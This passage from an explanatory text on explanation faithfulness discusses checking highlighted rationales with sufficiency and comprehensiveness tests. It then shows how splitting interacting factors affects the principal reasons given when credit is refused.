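An ordinary extract-then-predict model guarantees none of these, because its selector may already have determined the label. Jacovi and Goldberg reject making highlights more plausible instead, because users want to understand the decision, not be persuaded that it is right. They propose having the model classify the full text, select a highlight, and then check that the highlight alone produces the same label. People can correctly read such a highlight as evidence for a decision already made.

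This makes the claim clearer, but it may not help the person contesting the decision. A classifier might label the review negative because of "Iran", even though "disappointed" alone would also produce a negative label. Highlighting only "disappointed" would then pass the check without revealing the role of "Iran". The check is a yes-or-no version of sufficiency, so it has the same weaknesses, and the question cut to "did" would also pass. A comprehensiveness test would help in the film example, because the label would stay negative after "disappointed" was deleted, which would suggest that the classifier had another reason.

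### Reasons for refusing credit

Some explanations have a purpose set by law. In the United States, a lender that refuses someone credit must state the principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues use this requirement to show how an explanation's purpose can narrow the choice of a faithfulness measure, although their models use financial data rather than text.

Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed explaining a rejection by comparing the applicant with an approved reference applicant and dividing the difference in their risk scores among factors such as missed payments. The explanation depends on which reference applicant is used. Since a notice should tell people where they fell short, Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference applicant close to the approval threshold. The bank's method allows this, but its published example uses a much stronger applicant.

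The purpose doesn't determine how to handle factors that interact. In their example, a short credit history and high use of available credit add 4 to the risk score only when they occur together. The bank's method splits this effect equally between them.

| Factor | Share of the risk score | Fall in the risk score if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
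| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of available credit | 2 | 4 |

A notice with two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries, though correcting either of the other factors would help more. If the lender's figure for credit use were wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case. It would fail when either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, because correcting only one would change nothing, just as deleting only "superb" or only "excellent" changed nothing.
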